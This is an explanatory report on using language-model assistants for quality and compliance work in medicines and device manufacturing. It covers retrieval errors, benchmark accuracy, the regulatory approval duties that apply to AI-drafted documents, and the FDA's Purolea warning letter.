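# Language-model assistants in regulated manufacturing: where human review of quality and compliance answers must remain

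## Quality work in regulated manufacturing and what the assistant does in it

Manufacturers of medicines, medical devices and other regulated goods employ quality staff to decide whether products and manufacturing procedures meet the rules. Some now use language-model assistants to answer questions about procedures and regulations, draft quality documents, suggest how serious a problem is and summarise the evidence for a decision. The assistant's text can be wrong, and the law still holds people responsible for decisions based on it. The usual safeguard is human review, in which a qualified person checks the text before anyone acts on it. How much review each use needs depends on the work quality staff do and where the assistant's text enters it.

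### Good manufacturing practice and the quality unit

Good manufacturing practice (GMP, or CGMP in the United States, where the C stands for "current") is the set of legally backed rules for making medicines of consistent quality. *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains why the rules are needed. Patients cannot usually see, smell or feel whether a tablet is sound, and testing finished tablets is not enough to ensure quality. A manufacturer may test only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million, since most of the batch has to go to patients. The rules therefore also cover equipment, training, written procedures and records. US law treats a drug made in breach of them as "adulterated" even if the drug itself has no defect. A bad procedure or a false record is therefore a legal problem in itself, and an assistant helps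 write both procedures and records.

The European Commission's *Pharmaceutical Quality System* (2013), the first chapter of the EU's GMP guide, treats GMP as part of quality management, which covers everything a firm organises so that its medicines are fit for their intended use. Quality control, meaning sampling, testing and release, is one part of GMP. The Commission consulted on a revision of the chapter until 3 December 2025, according to GMP Publishing's news notice *EC* (2025), so manufacturers should check which version applies.

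Production staff have output targets, and a batch held back for investigation counts against them, so they are badly placed to judge whether it is fit to ship. For this reason, the second chapter of the EU guide (European Commission, 2014) requires the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other. In the United States, the section of the federal regulations headed *Responsibilities of quality control unit* gives a separate quality unit the authority to approve or reject materials, finished drugs and the procedures that affect them.

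On an ordinary day, someone in that unit might approve a revised cleaning procedure, tell an operator whether an overdue calibration label stops the line, and review a batch record, which documents how one batch was made and tested and may run to hundreds of entries. They will usually also have a deviation or two to investigate (recorded departures from an approved procedure or specification) and a decision to make about a corrective and preventive action (CAPA), which is meant to fix a problem and stop it recurring. Device makers work under separate quality-system rules, but much of the daily work is similar.

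### A deviation on a tablet press

A rotary tablet press compresses powder into tablets between punches mounted on a rotating ring called the turret. In an invented example, the approved instructions for one product limit the turret to 60 revolutions per minute, but on a night shift the press runs at 70 for ten minutes before the operator notices and slows it down. The steps described next come from the rules.

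The operator first has to write the deviation down. US regulations require firms to record and justify any deviation from written production procedures (eCFR, an up-to-date but unofficial online version of the Code of Federal Regulations). In the EU, a competent person should approve the deviation in writing, usually in the batch record, according to the training provider ECA's *The true Effort behind a GMP Deviation*, which follows a deviation through the EU clauses.

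Next, someone grades the deviation as minor, major or critical. GMP Publishing's *Criticality classifications of deviations* suggests borrowing the definitions that PIC/S, an international scheme of medicines inspectorates, wrote for inspectors. Under those definitions, a deviation is critical if the product endangers the patient or poses a significant risk. The depth of the investigation should match the risk, so too low a grade can lead to an investigation that isn't thorough enough.

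Whether running the press slightly too fast for ten minutes matters depends on how speed affects the tablets. *Advanced QbD-Based Process Optimization of Clopidogrel Tablets*, a study of an anti-clotting drug made on a press with 36 punch stations, found that turret speed and feeder speed had the greatest effect on tablet weight, which is directly related to how much drug a tablet contains. A second study of the same drug, *The Effect of Formulation Variables on the Manufacturability of Clopidogrel Tablets*, found that faster rotation gave tablets that crushed more easily and disintegrated sooner, perhaps because the punches spent less time pressing the powder. Both results concern one drug, so the investigator would want the site's own data for the product under investigation.

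A quick answer is also hard to justify because the routine sample may contain no tablets from the ten minutes in question. At 70 revolutions per minute, a 36-station press making one tablet per station per turn produces 25,200 tablets in ten minutes, or 1.26 percent of a batch of 2 million. A random sample of 100 tablets would contain about one of them on average. The chance that it contains none is (1 − 0.0126)^100, or about 28 percent. A pass on the routine sample is therefore weak evidence about those ten minutes, and the investigator should try to locate the affected tablets and test them separately for weight, disintegration and dissolution.

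The investigator then looks for the cause. The European Commission says that a firm blaming human error, such as an operator setting the wrong speed, should justify that finding and take care not to overlook faults in the process, the procedure or the system. Suppose the investigator finds that the press had loaded the settings of a different product, one with a limit of 75. Other batches may then have run on the wrong settings too. Under the US rule on *Production record review*, an investigation into an unexplained discrepancy or a failed batch must extend to other batches and products that may share the problem.

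The CAPA here might be to correct the settings file and change the press software so that it blocks a start when the product code and the settings do not match. Some months later, someone checks whether the change worked. Meanwhile, the firm must decide what to do with the batch. In the United States, the quality unit reviews the records before release. In the EU, a Qualified Person, the named individual who must certify each batch, may certify a batch with an unexpected deviation only after a thorough investigation and an assessment of the deviation's impact on quality, safety and efficacy. The firm considers the deviation again in its product quality review, which is normally annual. There it looks at significant deviations together and asks whether its corrective actions had any effect.

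### Language models, retrieval and agents

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. It answers a question by adding one likely piece of text at a time, based on the text so far. On its own it has no access to a site's documents, so if asked for the speed limit of the press above, it could at best offer a plausible number.

Retrieval-augmented generation deals with this by searching the site's documents before the model answers. The system splits the documents into passages and stores each with a numerical representation of its meaning. When someone asks a question, the system finds the passages whose representations are closest to the question's and gives them to the model with the question. The model then answers from the approved instructions for that product, if the search has found them.

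An agent is a language model that can operate other software in several steps. It might query the deviation database, read the speed log from the press, calculate how many tablets fall within the ten minutes and use the result in a report. This saves more work than a single answer does, but it also gives the reviewer more intermediate steps to check, any of which could be wrong.

### Four uses of an assistant

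Staff could use an assistant at nearly every stage of the tablet-press case. They could make four kinds of request: to answer a question, draft a document, propose a classification or prepare an assessment of evidence.

| Stage | What someone could ask | Use |
|---|---|---|
| The operator notices the speed | Do ten minutes above the limit need a deviation report? | Answering a question |
| Report | Turn these notes and the press log into a deviation report | Drafting a document |
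| Grading | Is this minor, major or critical? | Proposing a classification |
| Investigation | What do earlier speed deviations suggest about the cause? | Preparing an assessment |
| CAPA | Revise the changeover procedure to include a settings check | Drafting a document |
| Batch decision | Summarise the evidence on the affected tablets | Preparing an assessment |
| Product quality review | Sort the year's deviations by type of cause | Proposing a classification |

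The reviewer's task depends on how the assistant is used. A reviewer can often check an answer to a question quickly by opening the cited procedure and confirming that the version is current and the passage applies to the product. The greater risk is that an operator on a night shift may act on the answer without anyone from quality having seen it. If the answer is "no report needed", there will be no deviation record to review later.

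A draft takes longer to check because the reviewer must compare it with the facts line by line, and nothing on the page shows what was left out. A classification is a single word, so a reviewer can agree with it in a second, but checking it properly means going back to the definitions and the evidence. Every later step depends on the classification.

Assessments are the hardest to review. If the assistant searches 400 old deviations and presents six, the reviewer can check whether those six are accurate by reading them. But the reviewer would have to repeat some of the search to learn whether the assistant left out a seventh that pointed to the settings file.

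These categories overlap in practice. A request for a draft deviation report will often produce one that already includes a grade and a probable cause, though the user asked for neither. A firm that allows drafting but forbids classification would need to check what its drafts contain. The draft EU rules on AI in medicines manufacturing instead distinguish critical from non-critical applications, based on how a use affects patients, products and data.

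### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Regulators and researchers have more often described how companies use these systems than counted how many companies use them. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026) lists the applications of AI that companies discussed with EU regulators. Its 2024 entry on generative AI covers help with drafting regulatory documents. The 2025 entry is broader and covers companies using or exploring generative AI to draft regulatory submissions and technical documentation, or to generate answers to queries. A separate entry lists AI as "used or explored" in manufacturing and supply but does not specify the kind of AI. "Used or explored" may mean routine use at one company and a trial at another, and the agency did not set out to conduct a systematic review.

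The same report describes regulators adopting similar tools. The Swedish Medical Products Agency has added REGULUS, a generative system that processes documents and answers regulatory questions, to a toolbox open to regulators across the EU. Workshops with national authorities produced a list of 61 possible uses of AI, with drafting, summarising and document search among the main areas.

IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, a 2026 paper from the international federation of research-based drug companies, mentions potential applications to support trained staff, such as proposed text for reports, trend analysis and advanced search. The federation wants its members to have room to use these applications.

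*It’s not the AI,… it’s the way you use it* (Mayer-Negm, 2025) gives the closest view of deviation work. Mayer-Negm interviewed six senior quality professionals at five pharmaceutical organisations between March and May 2025. They described language models as support for documentation and for spotting early trends in deviations. Mayer-Negm, who heads quality operations at a Boehringer Ingelheim company but did the study independently of it, chose people with exposure to AI or digital tools, so the sample leans towards firms that had already started using them. The interviews are also more than a year old, which is a long time in this field. Drafting and question answering seem to have reached regulated companies, but the interviews can't establish an adoption rate.

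### What quality work requires of an assistant

In a 2025 article in *Engineering Reports*, a research group at RWTH Aachen University analysed the requirements for language-model assistants in manufacturing quality management. The follow-up by Galdino, Grahl and colleagues (2026), *A Human-Centred Architecture for Large Language Models-Cognitive Assistants in Manufacturing*, restates the 14 requirements that software can put into practice. Several concern the output: reliable performance, accurate language, trustworthiness and resistance to hostile input. Others concern people, including keeping a human in the loop, designing around the user and developing a skilled workforce. The assistant should also contain industry-specific knowledge, suit factory conditions and "ensure compliance integrity".

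This is a sensible checklist, but it is too general to test against. "Ensure accurate language output" sets no error rate, and the list does not rank accuracy against other qualities, such as adaptability, when they conflict. The group also worked from ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, which does not give a quality unit the legal powers it has in a US drug plant.

Galdino and colleagues built a more specific design on these requirements, especially for corrections. Users flag a wrong answer as "insufficient" and an incomplete one as "extend". Supervisors may rewrite the answer and attach documents. Before the correction enters the document store, it must pass a fact check and a check for text that could manipulate the model. A person, a language model or both can perform either check. The group was responding in part to an earlier assistant in a detergent factory, which added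 operators' knowledge to its store. Employees liked that assistant and reported better knowledge sharing, but it had no mechanism for approving procedures or keeping the store up to date.

The new design only partly closes that gap. Its fact check tests whether the new text stays within the context supplied with the correction, so a wrong answer could pass if a supervisor attaches a superseded procedure. In a medicines plant, text that tells operators how to run a press is also in effect a procedure, which a production supervisor has no authority to approve alone. Seven academic experts discussed the design in two online focus groups and accepted the final version, but the research group has not yet tried it in a factory.

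The professionals Mayer-Negm interviewed complained that investigations were rushed to meet deadlines and that "human error" was the standard finding. They wanted to use a language model as a devil's advocate, to propose other explanations when a team has settled on one too early. The 14 requirements barely address this use. The interviewees did not think a model was fit to determine a root cause or a CAPA by itself, and all of them wanted human oversight.

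This wish conflicts somewhat with how assistants are already used. An assistant that drafts quickly helps a team close its deviation on time, whereas one that raises objections slows the team down. Where deadlines drive the work, staff will presumably choose the first kind, and the tablet-press report will be better written but still give "operator error" as the cause. Mayer-Negm recommends starting with low-risk tasks, such as drafting text for minor deviations. That limits the harm only if the deviations really are minor, and in the tablet-press case someone had to grade the deviation before anyone knew that the press had loaded another product's settings.

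## How the assistant produces an answer, and the errors it makes

When an operator asks an assistant whether ten minutes above the speed limit needs a deviation report, the answer depends on other software as well as the language model. That software first extracts the text of the site's documents and then searches it, and a final check may compare the answer's quotations with the originals. An error at any step can produce a wrong answer that reads well, and the reviewer normally sees only the answer and its citations.

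### Turning documents into passages

The software first has to extract plain text from the files, and many quality documents are scans of signed paper. *RegGuard* (Yang, Bian and Tang, 2026) describes an assistant for the drug company Roche that answers questions from its compliance reports, procedures and quality records. The ordinary text reader failed on 140 of 454 PDF files. Optical character recognition, which turns pictures of text into text, cut the failures to five. Without it, the assistant would have had no text from almost a third of the PDFs, and users could not have told from its answers that anything was missing.

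Those counts cover only whether the software extracted any text. Even when it does, tables are a common source of errors. Suppose a settings table lists products in one column and turret speed limits in the next. If the software skips an empty cell, every later number moves up a row, and a product with a limit of 60 revolutions per minute may be given the next product's limit of 75. The assistant would then give the wrong limit while citing the correct document and page. A reviewer who opens the original PDF will see the mistake at once, but one who reads only the extracted passage will not.

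Next, the software splits the text. A common method cuts at paragraph breaks, then at smaller breaks, until each piece fits a size limit. This can separate a rule from its exception. If section 5 of a procedure sets a general speed limit and an appendix sets a lower one for one product, a search may return section 5 alone. To reduce this problem, Yang and colleagues joined neighbouring pieces with similar meanings, then looked further ahead in the document for related ones. With five passages retrieved per question, their method found the right file for 75 percent of questions, up from 66 percent.

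Longer passages can make retrieval worse. Hillebrand, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Risk and Quality Assurance*, built a chatbot that answers compliance questions from staff at the German arm of the audit firm PwC. When they raised the maximum passage length from 512 to 2,048 tokens (word fragments), the score for the retrieved material fell from 2.80 to 2.29 out of 5. A long passage covers several subjects, which probably makes it a weaker match for a question about any one of them.

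The index also has to be updated when the document system changes. The Roche assistant compares timestamps and file fingerprints to detect new, changed and deleted files. That works when someone overwrites or deletes the old version of a procedure. But if version 4 stays in the folder beside version 5, the version 4 file has not changed, so its passages stay in the index unless someone marks them as superseded.

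### Finding the right passage

The usual measure of how close a passage is to the question is cosine similarity:

sim(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| |d|)

Here q and d are the lists of numbers that represent the question and the passage. The result is close to 1 when the two lists point in nearly the same direction, which happens when the texts are about similar things. The formula has no term for whether a document is in force, which product it covers or which country's law it belongs to. Two versions of a press instruction that differ in one number will score almost the same.

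If a superseded version of the press's instructions allowed 72 revolutions per minute, and the search returned that version, the assistant would tell the operator that the run at 70 was within the limit and needed no report. The quotation would be genuine, but the current limit is 60. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026), a paper on legal search, describes how language models without retrieval invented citations, whereas systems with retrieval tend to cite real documents that are out of date or structurally incomplete.

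The search can also retrieve passages from the wrong document when several documents have nearly identical wording. *Towards Reliable Retrieval in RAG Systems for Large Legal Datasets* (2025) found that when a standard system searched a set of contracts, over 95 percent of the passages it retrieved came from a document other than the one containing the answer. Contracts share so much language that the system kept finding the right sort of clause in the wrong agreement. Plants that write every procedure from one template can expect some of the same errors, since the cleaning instructions for ten presses may differ only in the equipment number and a few settings. Filtering by product, equipment and document status before comparing meanings should prevent many of these errors, provided the labels are complete.

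The model can mix US and EU rules in the same way. Suppose someone at an Irish plant asks who may release a batch once the investigation closes. The search returns an EU passage on deviations and a US passage on the quality unit, and the model combines them into "The quality unit may release the batch after a satisfactory investigation." Both parts of that sentence have real sources, but it leaves out the Qualified Person, who must certify the batch in the EU.

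To improve the search, Hillebrand and colleagues combined similarity with keyword matching, which helps with exact strings such as document numbers, and doubled the weight of internal documents. Answers scored 3.60 out of 5 with keywords alone, 3.72 with similarity alone and 3.76 with both. The 0.04 difference between similarity alone and the combination is about as large as the spread between repeated runs, so it is weak evidence that adding keywords helps.

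Yang and colleagues added a second model that reads the question and each candidate passage together and reorders the list. Their best version found the right file for 80 percent of questions, using fifteen passages. But with the simplest splitting method and no reordering, the share fell from 69 percent with three passages to 60 percent with fifteen, even though the longer list should contain everything in the shorter one. They don't explain this drop, which is a reason not to rely on the exact percentages.

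*StrucChunk* (2026), a study of how to split legal documents, claims that no model can answer correctly if the search misses the relevant provision. This is nearly always true for a site's own procedures, because the model has no other source for their content, but it is too strong for published regulations, which may have been in the model's training data. An answer drawn from training may be correct or may follow an earlier edition of the rule, and in either case the citation doesn't show where the answer came from.

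### Writing the answer

The model now receives the question, the passages and some standing instructions. In the PwC chatbot, these require it to give a document name and passage number after each fact, and to state when the supplied material contains no answer. Models mostly follow such instructions, but this isn't guaranteed, and the same question may produce a different answer the next time.

A model can also give a wrong answer when it has the correct passage. *Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (2026) reports that general-purpose models often missed the difference between "must" and "should" in legal tests, though this finding rests on a 2023 benchmark and current models may do better. GMP adds a further difficulty because the EU guide words most of its expectations with "should", but inspectors still expect a firm to meet them or justify an alternative. An assistant that reads "should"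 in its ordinary English sense can therefore wrongly call such a provision optional.

Procedures with many branches are harder still. *SOP-Maze* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models on 397 tasks from 23 kinds of work at Meituan, a Chinese company known for food delivery. In each task, the model received a written procedure and an input, usually a conversation, and had to give the outcome the procedure prescribes. The procedures averaged about 5,000 tokens. The best model got 132 tasks completely right, or one in three.

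Many of the errors involved departing from the prescribed procedure. Models skipped intermediate steps because they wrongly treated the conditions for a later step as met. They also applied a general rule where the procedure gave priority to a more specific one. In the tablet-press case, a site's procedure might grade short speed deviations as minor but require any deviation with an unknown cause to be graded at least major. A model that applied only the general rule would propose "minor" and could quote a real sentence from the procedure in support.

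The one-in-three figure should not be applied to a factory. The tasks came from customer service, sales and similar work, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Wang and colleagues also picked inputs that reflected users' difficulties with language models, and left some logical gaps in the procedures because real procedures have them. These kinds of error are still worth testing for, since deviation procedures contain the same nested conditions and exceptions.

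*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026), a more recent test, looked closely at citations. It put 110 questions about the EU AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, to eight assistants. For each question, an expert wrote up to five points that a correct answer must contain and listed the provisions the answer should cite. Another language model then marked each point as met or missed. A person rechecked 50 of its judgments and agreed with all of them.

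Five of the assistants were purpose-built and three were off-the-shelf systems. One off-the-shelf system, OpenAI's gpt-5.5 with a basic search that supplied five passages from the Act, found 98.5 percent of the expected articles and annexes, but only 90.5 percent of the expected provisions when the paragraph also had to match. It also cited about one unneeded provision for every needed one, so a reviewer would open about twice as many references as the question required.

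The correctness of an answer was also only weakly related to the correctness of its references. Across all the assistants, the two had a rank correlation of 0.18, where 1 means they rise together perfectly. This may be partly because most answers scored high on both, which leaves little variation to correlate. Clear, professional language did not reliably indicate a good answer either. The weakest assistant's answers passed a check for such language 97 percent of the time, but it fully answered only 63 percent of the questions.

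A citation can also point to a real rule that does not support the claim. An assistant might write that US law requires a deviation investigation to close within 30 days and cite the federal rule on production record review. That rule requires an investigation and a written record, but it sets no such deadline. Many firms set a 30-day target in their own procedures, so the claim will look familiar to a reviewer.

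### Checking quotations and queries

Some assistants check the answer before they show it. A simple program can search the source document for each quotation and block any that doesn't appear there word for word. This stops invented quotations, but it doesn't catch the sentence from the superseded press instruction, or a quotation that omits an exception because it is cut off just before the word "except".

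A more demanding check uses a second model to test whether the cited passage supports the claim. This could catch the unsupported 30-day deadline. But if the second model is given only the retrieved passages, the check will still pass the old speed limit, because the old instruction supports it.

Agents that query databases need other checks, and one experiment shows that many queries can pass a check and still be wrong. *Benchmarking Local LLMs for Natural-Language-to-SQL Querying in Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing* (Bhetwal, Bastakoti and colleagues, 2026) tested four small models running on a laptop. The researchers built an artificial plant database with about 63,000 rows on batches, equipment and cleaning cycles. They wrote 60 questions, each with a reference query, and had the models turn the questions into database queries. A program checked that each query only read data and used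 only the permitted tables.

Llama 3.1 8B, the best model on this check, passed 93 percent of the questions, and Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B passed 88 percent. The team then ran the queries and measured how much their results overlapped with those of the reference queries, dividing the number of rows in both results by the number in either. If the reference query returns ten batches and the model's query returns eight of those plus two others, the overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. The average overlap was 0.30 for Llama and 0.34 for Qwen.

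A query with a date filter one day off runs without an error, passes the check and gives the investigator a list with a batch missing. However, the overlap score is so strict that a query that finds the right batches but includes an extra column counts as having no rows in common with the reference, so the low averages exaggerate how often the information was useless. These were also small, older models, and a large current model would very probably write better queries. The check would be no more informative, because it tests permission to read a table and has no record of what the user meant to ask.

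### Requirements the user did not ask about

Suppose the operator corrects the press speed and asks the assistant whether the press may restart. The assistant finds the restart instructions and answers yes, with an accurate citation. The answer omits a requirement in the site's deviation procedure to keep the tablets from those ten minutes apart until quality staff decide what to do with them. The operator doesn't know about this requirement and so doesn't ask about it. The tablets go into the same container as the rest, and nobody can test them separately.

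A reviewer who follows every citation in that answer will find them all correct. But the citations support only what the assistant wrote, so they do not point to a requirement it left out. Such omissions are most dangerous when the user knows little about the requirements. One US drug maker told the FDA that it had not known process validation (documented evidence that a process does what it should) was legally required because its AI agent never mentioned it, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026).

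These systems are likely to omit relevant material, partly because the search ranks passages by their similarity to the question. A rule about segregating tablets can rank low for a question about restarting a press because the two have little in common. Developers also often ask for short answers. In the AI Act test, the off-the-shelf systems had standing instructions to give accurate and concise answers "in a few sentences", and assistants lost marks for writing more than the expert had.

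That test does measure one kind of omission, where an answer lacks part of what the question asked for. The gpt-5.5 system with basic search covered 95 percent of the required points and answered 89 percent of the questions fully. It missed around 13 of about 288 points, spread over about 12 questions, so most of its failed answers missed only one point.

Virgolin and colleagues also list the ten questions that the assistants failed most often, and for five of them the recorded fault is an omission. One asked when a provider may use sensitive personal data to correct bias in an AI system, and what safeguards apply. The example answer listed access controls and confidentiality but left out compliance with data protection law. An answer like this is harder for a quality reviewer to catch than a plainly wrong one, because everything in it may be true.

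Asking the assistant to reconsider its answer may not help much. In a second version of the test, a simulated user replied that the answer might contain hallucinations, meaning invented content, and repeated the question. The gpt-5.5 system with basic search stayed at 89 percent, while the weakest off-the-shelf system improved from 71 to 77 percent. This version also began with a long earlier conversation, so the effect of the challenge alone is unclear.

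The benchmark could detect omissions only because an expert had listed the required points in advance. Nobody has such a list for a new question on a night shift, and Virgolin and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not carry over directly to live use. They also didn't test omissions like the one in the restart example, where the missing requirement lies outside the question. A reviewer can find that kind of omission only by starting from the rules that apply to the situation and working towards the answer.

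### What the accuracy figures measure

Developers report several scores for these assistants, and a dangerous answer can score high on one of them. The table shows how the false statement that the press limit is 72, drawn from the superseded instruction, would score on each.

| Measure | What it compares | Likely score for "the limit is 72" |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The answer and the question | High: it answers what the operator asked |
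| Groundedness or faithfulness | The answer and the retrieved passages | High: the old instruction supports it |
| File match | The retrieved files and the file with the answer | Low if each version counts as a separate file and the search missed the current one |
| Similarity to a reference answer | The general meaning of two texts | High: only the number differs |
| Correctness | The answer and an expert's required points | Low, if the expert used the current version |

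Papers also use the same name for different measures. Yang and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of an answer's statements that the retrieved passages support. *Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) for Evaluating Regulatory Compliance of Drug Information* describes it as factual accuracy against the ground truth, which is much closer to correctness. A quality manager comparing two products on "faithfulness" could be comparing different properties.

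The Roche results show how these measures can diverge. The best version scored 0.93 for faithfulness and 0.85 for groundedness, but the search missed the right file for about 20 percent of the questions. Even if all the unsupported statements, about 7 percent of the total, came from those questions, about two thirds of what the assistant wrote in reply to them would still have counted as faithful, assuming answers were of similar length. Those statements would have been faithful to files other than the one the question came from. Some of those files may have contained the same information, but where they did not, the assistant was accurately reporting the wrong document.

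The questions were also unlike those asked in real work. GPT-4 generated 967 question-and-answer pairs from 139 documents, and two compliance officers reviewed a 15 percent sample. They rated the answers 3.87 out of 5, but the questions only 2.89 for relevance to real compliance needs. GPT-4 wrote each question from a document that contained the answer, so the set can't be used to test what the assistant does when the documents have no answer, and it is a poor test of whether the assistant would mention a requirement found elsewhere.

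The PwC evaluation had better questions: thirteen experts, supervised by three senior specialists, wrote 124 question-and-answer pairs. With GPT-4o, the chatbot's answers averaged 3.79 out of 5 and the retrieved material 2.90. An average of 3.79 could come from uniformly decent answers or from many excellent ones and a few that were badly wrong, so it does not mean that 76 percent of the answers were right. A language model did the marking, and its scores correlated at 0.70 with the experts' own, accounting for about half the variation in the experts' scores. Its instructions were to penalise omitted detail only slightly, so an answer without a vital condition could still have scored well.

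Both of these assistants ran on GPT-4-generation models, so their scores are a poor estimate of how a new system would score. The AI Act test is the best guide to recent accuracy because it used gpt-5.5, which came out in the second quarter of 2026. If the 89 percent accuracy in that test held at a plant where staff asked 50 questions a day, about five answers a day would be wrong or incomplete.

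A plant's own figure could well be worse. The off-the-shelf system with basic search worked from one version of a single public law, in clean text, whereas an assistant in a medicines plant must handle scans, superseded versions, two or more legal systems and hundreds of similar procedures. But the test may have been too harsh on two questions, where the expert required a clear "no" and the marking model rejected "not necessarily". Virgolin and colleagues concede that this may partly reflect the expert's preference.

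A specialised product does not always give better results. Only two of the five purpose-built assistants beat all three off-the-shelf systems on the overall score, which also counted speed and brevity. The five fully answered between 63 and 90 percent of the questions. Bhetwal and colleagues found that Meditron 7B, a model with extra training on medical text, produced no acceptable query for any of the 60 questions. The database description was nearly as much text as the model could take in at once, but the model still failed on 30 of the questions when the team shortened the description.

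There is little evidence on GMP questions themselves. Companies have been designing systems for this kind of work for some time. *Smart Audit System Empowered by LLM* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2024), for example, proposed one at Apple for manufacturing quality audits. But the review *Large language models in healthcare quality management* found that evidence on pharmaceutical quality management came mainly from industry reports, with few peer-reviewed studies to validate the systems.

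The nearest large test from the regulator's side is *FDARxBench* (2026), which has more than 17,000 questions about drug labels and drew on advice from FDA assessors. A label describes a drug and its use, so the questions do not cover how a plant should make it. Some of the questions cannot be answered from the label, and the correct response is to decline. A test of a quality assistant needs such questions too, because an operator will eventually ask about something that no site procedure covers.

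## Who must approve what the assistant produces

An assistant's answer can read well and cite real documents but still be wrong, so it matters who is responsible for it. US and EU medicines rules already specify who must approve procedures, records and batches, and they make no exception for text drafted by software.

### Medicines in the United States and the EU

The main US provision is eCFR's *§ 211.22 Responsibilities of quality control unit*. It makes the quality control unit, which the industry calls the quality unit, responsible for approving or rejecting every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. A specification is the list of tests and limits that a material or product must meet. The unit must also approve or reject products that another company makes for the firm under contract.

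Section 211.100 requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve written production procedures, and the quality unit to review and approve them too, as Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) explains. A tablet-press procedure therefore needs approval from people who know the press as well as from quality staff. An assistant can do some of the drafting, but both approvals are still required.

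In the EU, the GMP guide's chapter on documentation expects authorised people to approve, sign and date instructions. Batch release depends on the Qualified Person, whose duties appear in the European Commission's *Annex 16* (2015). Before certifying a batch, the Qualified Person must personally ensure that the manufacturing licence permits the certification, that the batch meets any extra national requirements, and that the certification goes into a register. The Qualified Person also remains responsible for 21 further points, such as complete records and adequate investigations, but may delegate this work to trained staff or third parties. The Qualified Person should have continuing assurance that this reliance is "well founded".

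The Qualified Person may therefore see an assistant's work only after several other people have handled it. In the tablet-press case, an investigator might ask the assistant to summarise earlier speed deviations, a quality manager might approve the investigation report, and the Qualified Person might read only its conclusion. The annex allows certification after an unexpected deviation only if the product meets its registered specifications and the firm concludes that the effect on the batch is negligible. If the summary left out the deviation that pointed to the settings file, all three could accept, on incomplete evidence, that the effect was negligible. A Qualified Person who relies on such reports needs to know how investigators check the assistant's summaries.

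The table applies the rules to four things an assistant might produce in that case.

| Assistant's output | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Revised changeover procedure | The departments concerned and the quality unit approve it | Authorised people approve, sign and date it |
| Deviation report with a proposed grade | Staff record and justify the deviation; the quality unit reviews it with the batch's records | A competent person approves the deviation; the Qualified Person takes it into account |
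| Summary of evidence on the batch | The quality unit approves or rejects the batch | The Qualified Person certifies the batch or declines to |
| Answer to an operator's question | No separate approval in the regulations, but the operator must follow the approved procedure | No separate approval in Annex 16, but the approved instructions still apply |

The last row is the least settled because the rules don't clearly require anyone from quality to see the answer before an operator acts on it. An operator who acts on a wrong answer still departs from the approved procedure, which is a deviation whether the advice came from software or a colleague.

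### Medical devices, food and aircraft parts

US device makers have been subject to an amended part 820 since 2 February 2026, and the FDA says inspections now check compliance with it. The amended part incorporates ISO 13485, the international standard for device quality systems, so most of these companies' quality duties now come from that standard.

ISO 13485 requires top management to define and document who is responsible for what, rather than setting up a quality unit with fixed legal powers. Management must also give people who verify quality-related work the independence and authority they need. Someone must review and approve each controlled document before the firm issues it, and the firm must record who authorised the release of a product. Who must approve an assistant's draft therefore depends largely on the device maker's own quality manual.

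ISO 13485 requires rework instructions to go through the same review and approval as the original procedure. One of the first warning letters under the amended rules went to Linemaster Switch Corporation, which makes foot pedals, including some that control medical lasers. According to The FDA Group, a consultancy, an assembler there missed a screw-tightening step, and a supervisor had every unit in the job tightened and recalibrated. The FDA objected that nobody had written down the rework instructions. If the supervisor had asked an assistant for the steps and printed the reply, Linemaster would have had written instructions, but they would still have needed review and approval.

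Device makers may also want to draft risk assessments with an assistant. FDA Law Blog's *The QMSR is Here* (2026) reports that more than 20 percent of device inspectors' written observations now concern risk management, and that both of the first two warning letters included such observations. Inspectors are therefore likely to read an assistant's draft of a risk assessment closely.

Part 117 of the US federal food regulations requires a "preventive controls qualified individual" to prepare a facility's food safety plan or oversee its preparation. This person qualifies through training or job experience and need not be an employee. The owner, operator or agent in charge of the facility must sign the plan. If an assistant drafts the plan, the qualified individual must still oversee its content, and the owner's signature does not meet that requirement.

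In European aerospace manufacturing, an approved production organisation authorises named certifying staff to sign release certificates for parts. It must ensure that their knowledge, background and experience suit the task, and record the scope of each person's authority. Someone authorised to release only brake components cannot release an engine part, even if an assistant supplies a convincing summary of its inspection records. A medicines plant could similarly authorise each reviewer for particular kinds of document, such as cleaning procedures or deviation reports.

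### The Purolea warning letter

The FDA applied the drug rules to AI-written documents in *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), a letter dated 2 April 2026. Purolea made homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan, including products labelled for shingles and genital herpes. Investigators inspected the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025, and the firm told them it had used AI agents to help it comply with FDA regulations. The agents had produced drug specifications, procedures, and master production or control records. A master record is the template for each batch's record, so an error in it can recur in every batch.

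The investigators also found that Purolea had distributed its products without process validation. When they pointed this out, the firm replied that it had not known of the requirement because its AI agent's output never included it. *What You're Not Told by AI*, a post by Hubmayr on an industry association's blog, paraphrases this reply but puts it in quotation marks. The FDA reported the reply only indirectly. It also redacted what was probably the tool's name, so readers can't tell whether Purolea used a general chatbot or a specialised product.

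The agency found that Purolea had violated section 211.22(c) by failing to review the AI-generated documents for accuracy and compliance with CGMP. It also cited section 211.100 for the missing process validation, which it gave as an example of "overreliance" on AI. The agency applied existing rules, neither of which mentions AI.

Purolea had already stopped production. The FDA asked how it would verify the products still on the market, and asked it to commit to corrective action, such as recalls, if complaints or tests showed they were substandard. If the firm plans to make drugs again, it must notify the agency first and resolve all the deficiencies. The FDA also advised it to hire a qualified consultant to audit the entire operation. If Purolea uses AI to help with CGMP activities, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations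 from an AI agent".

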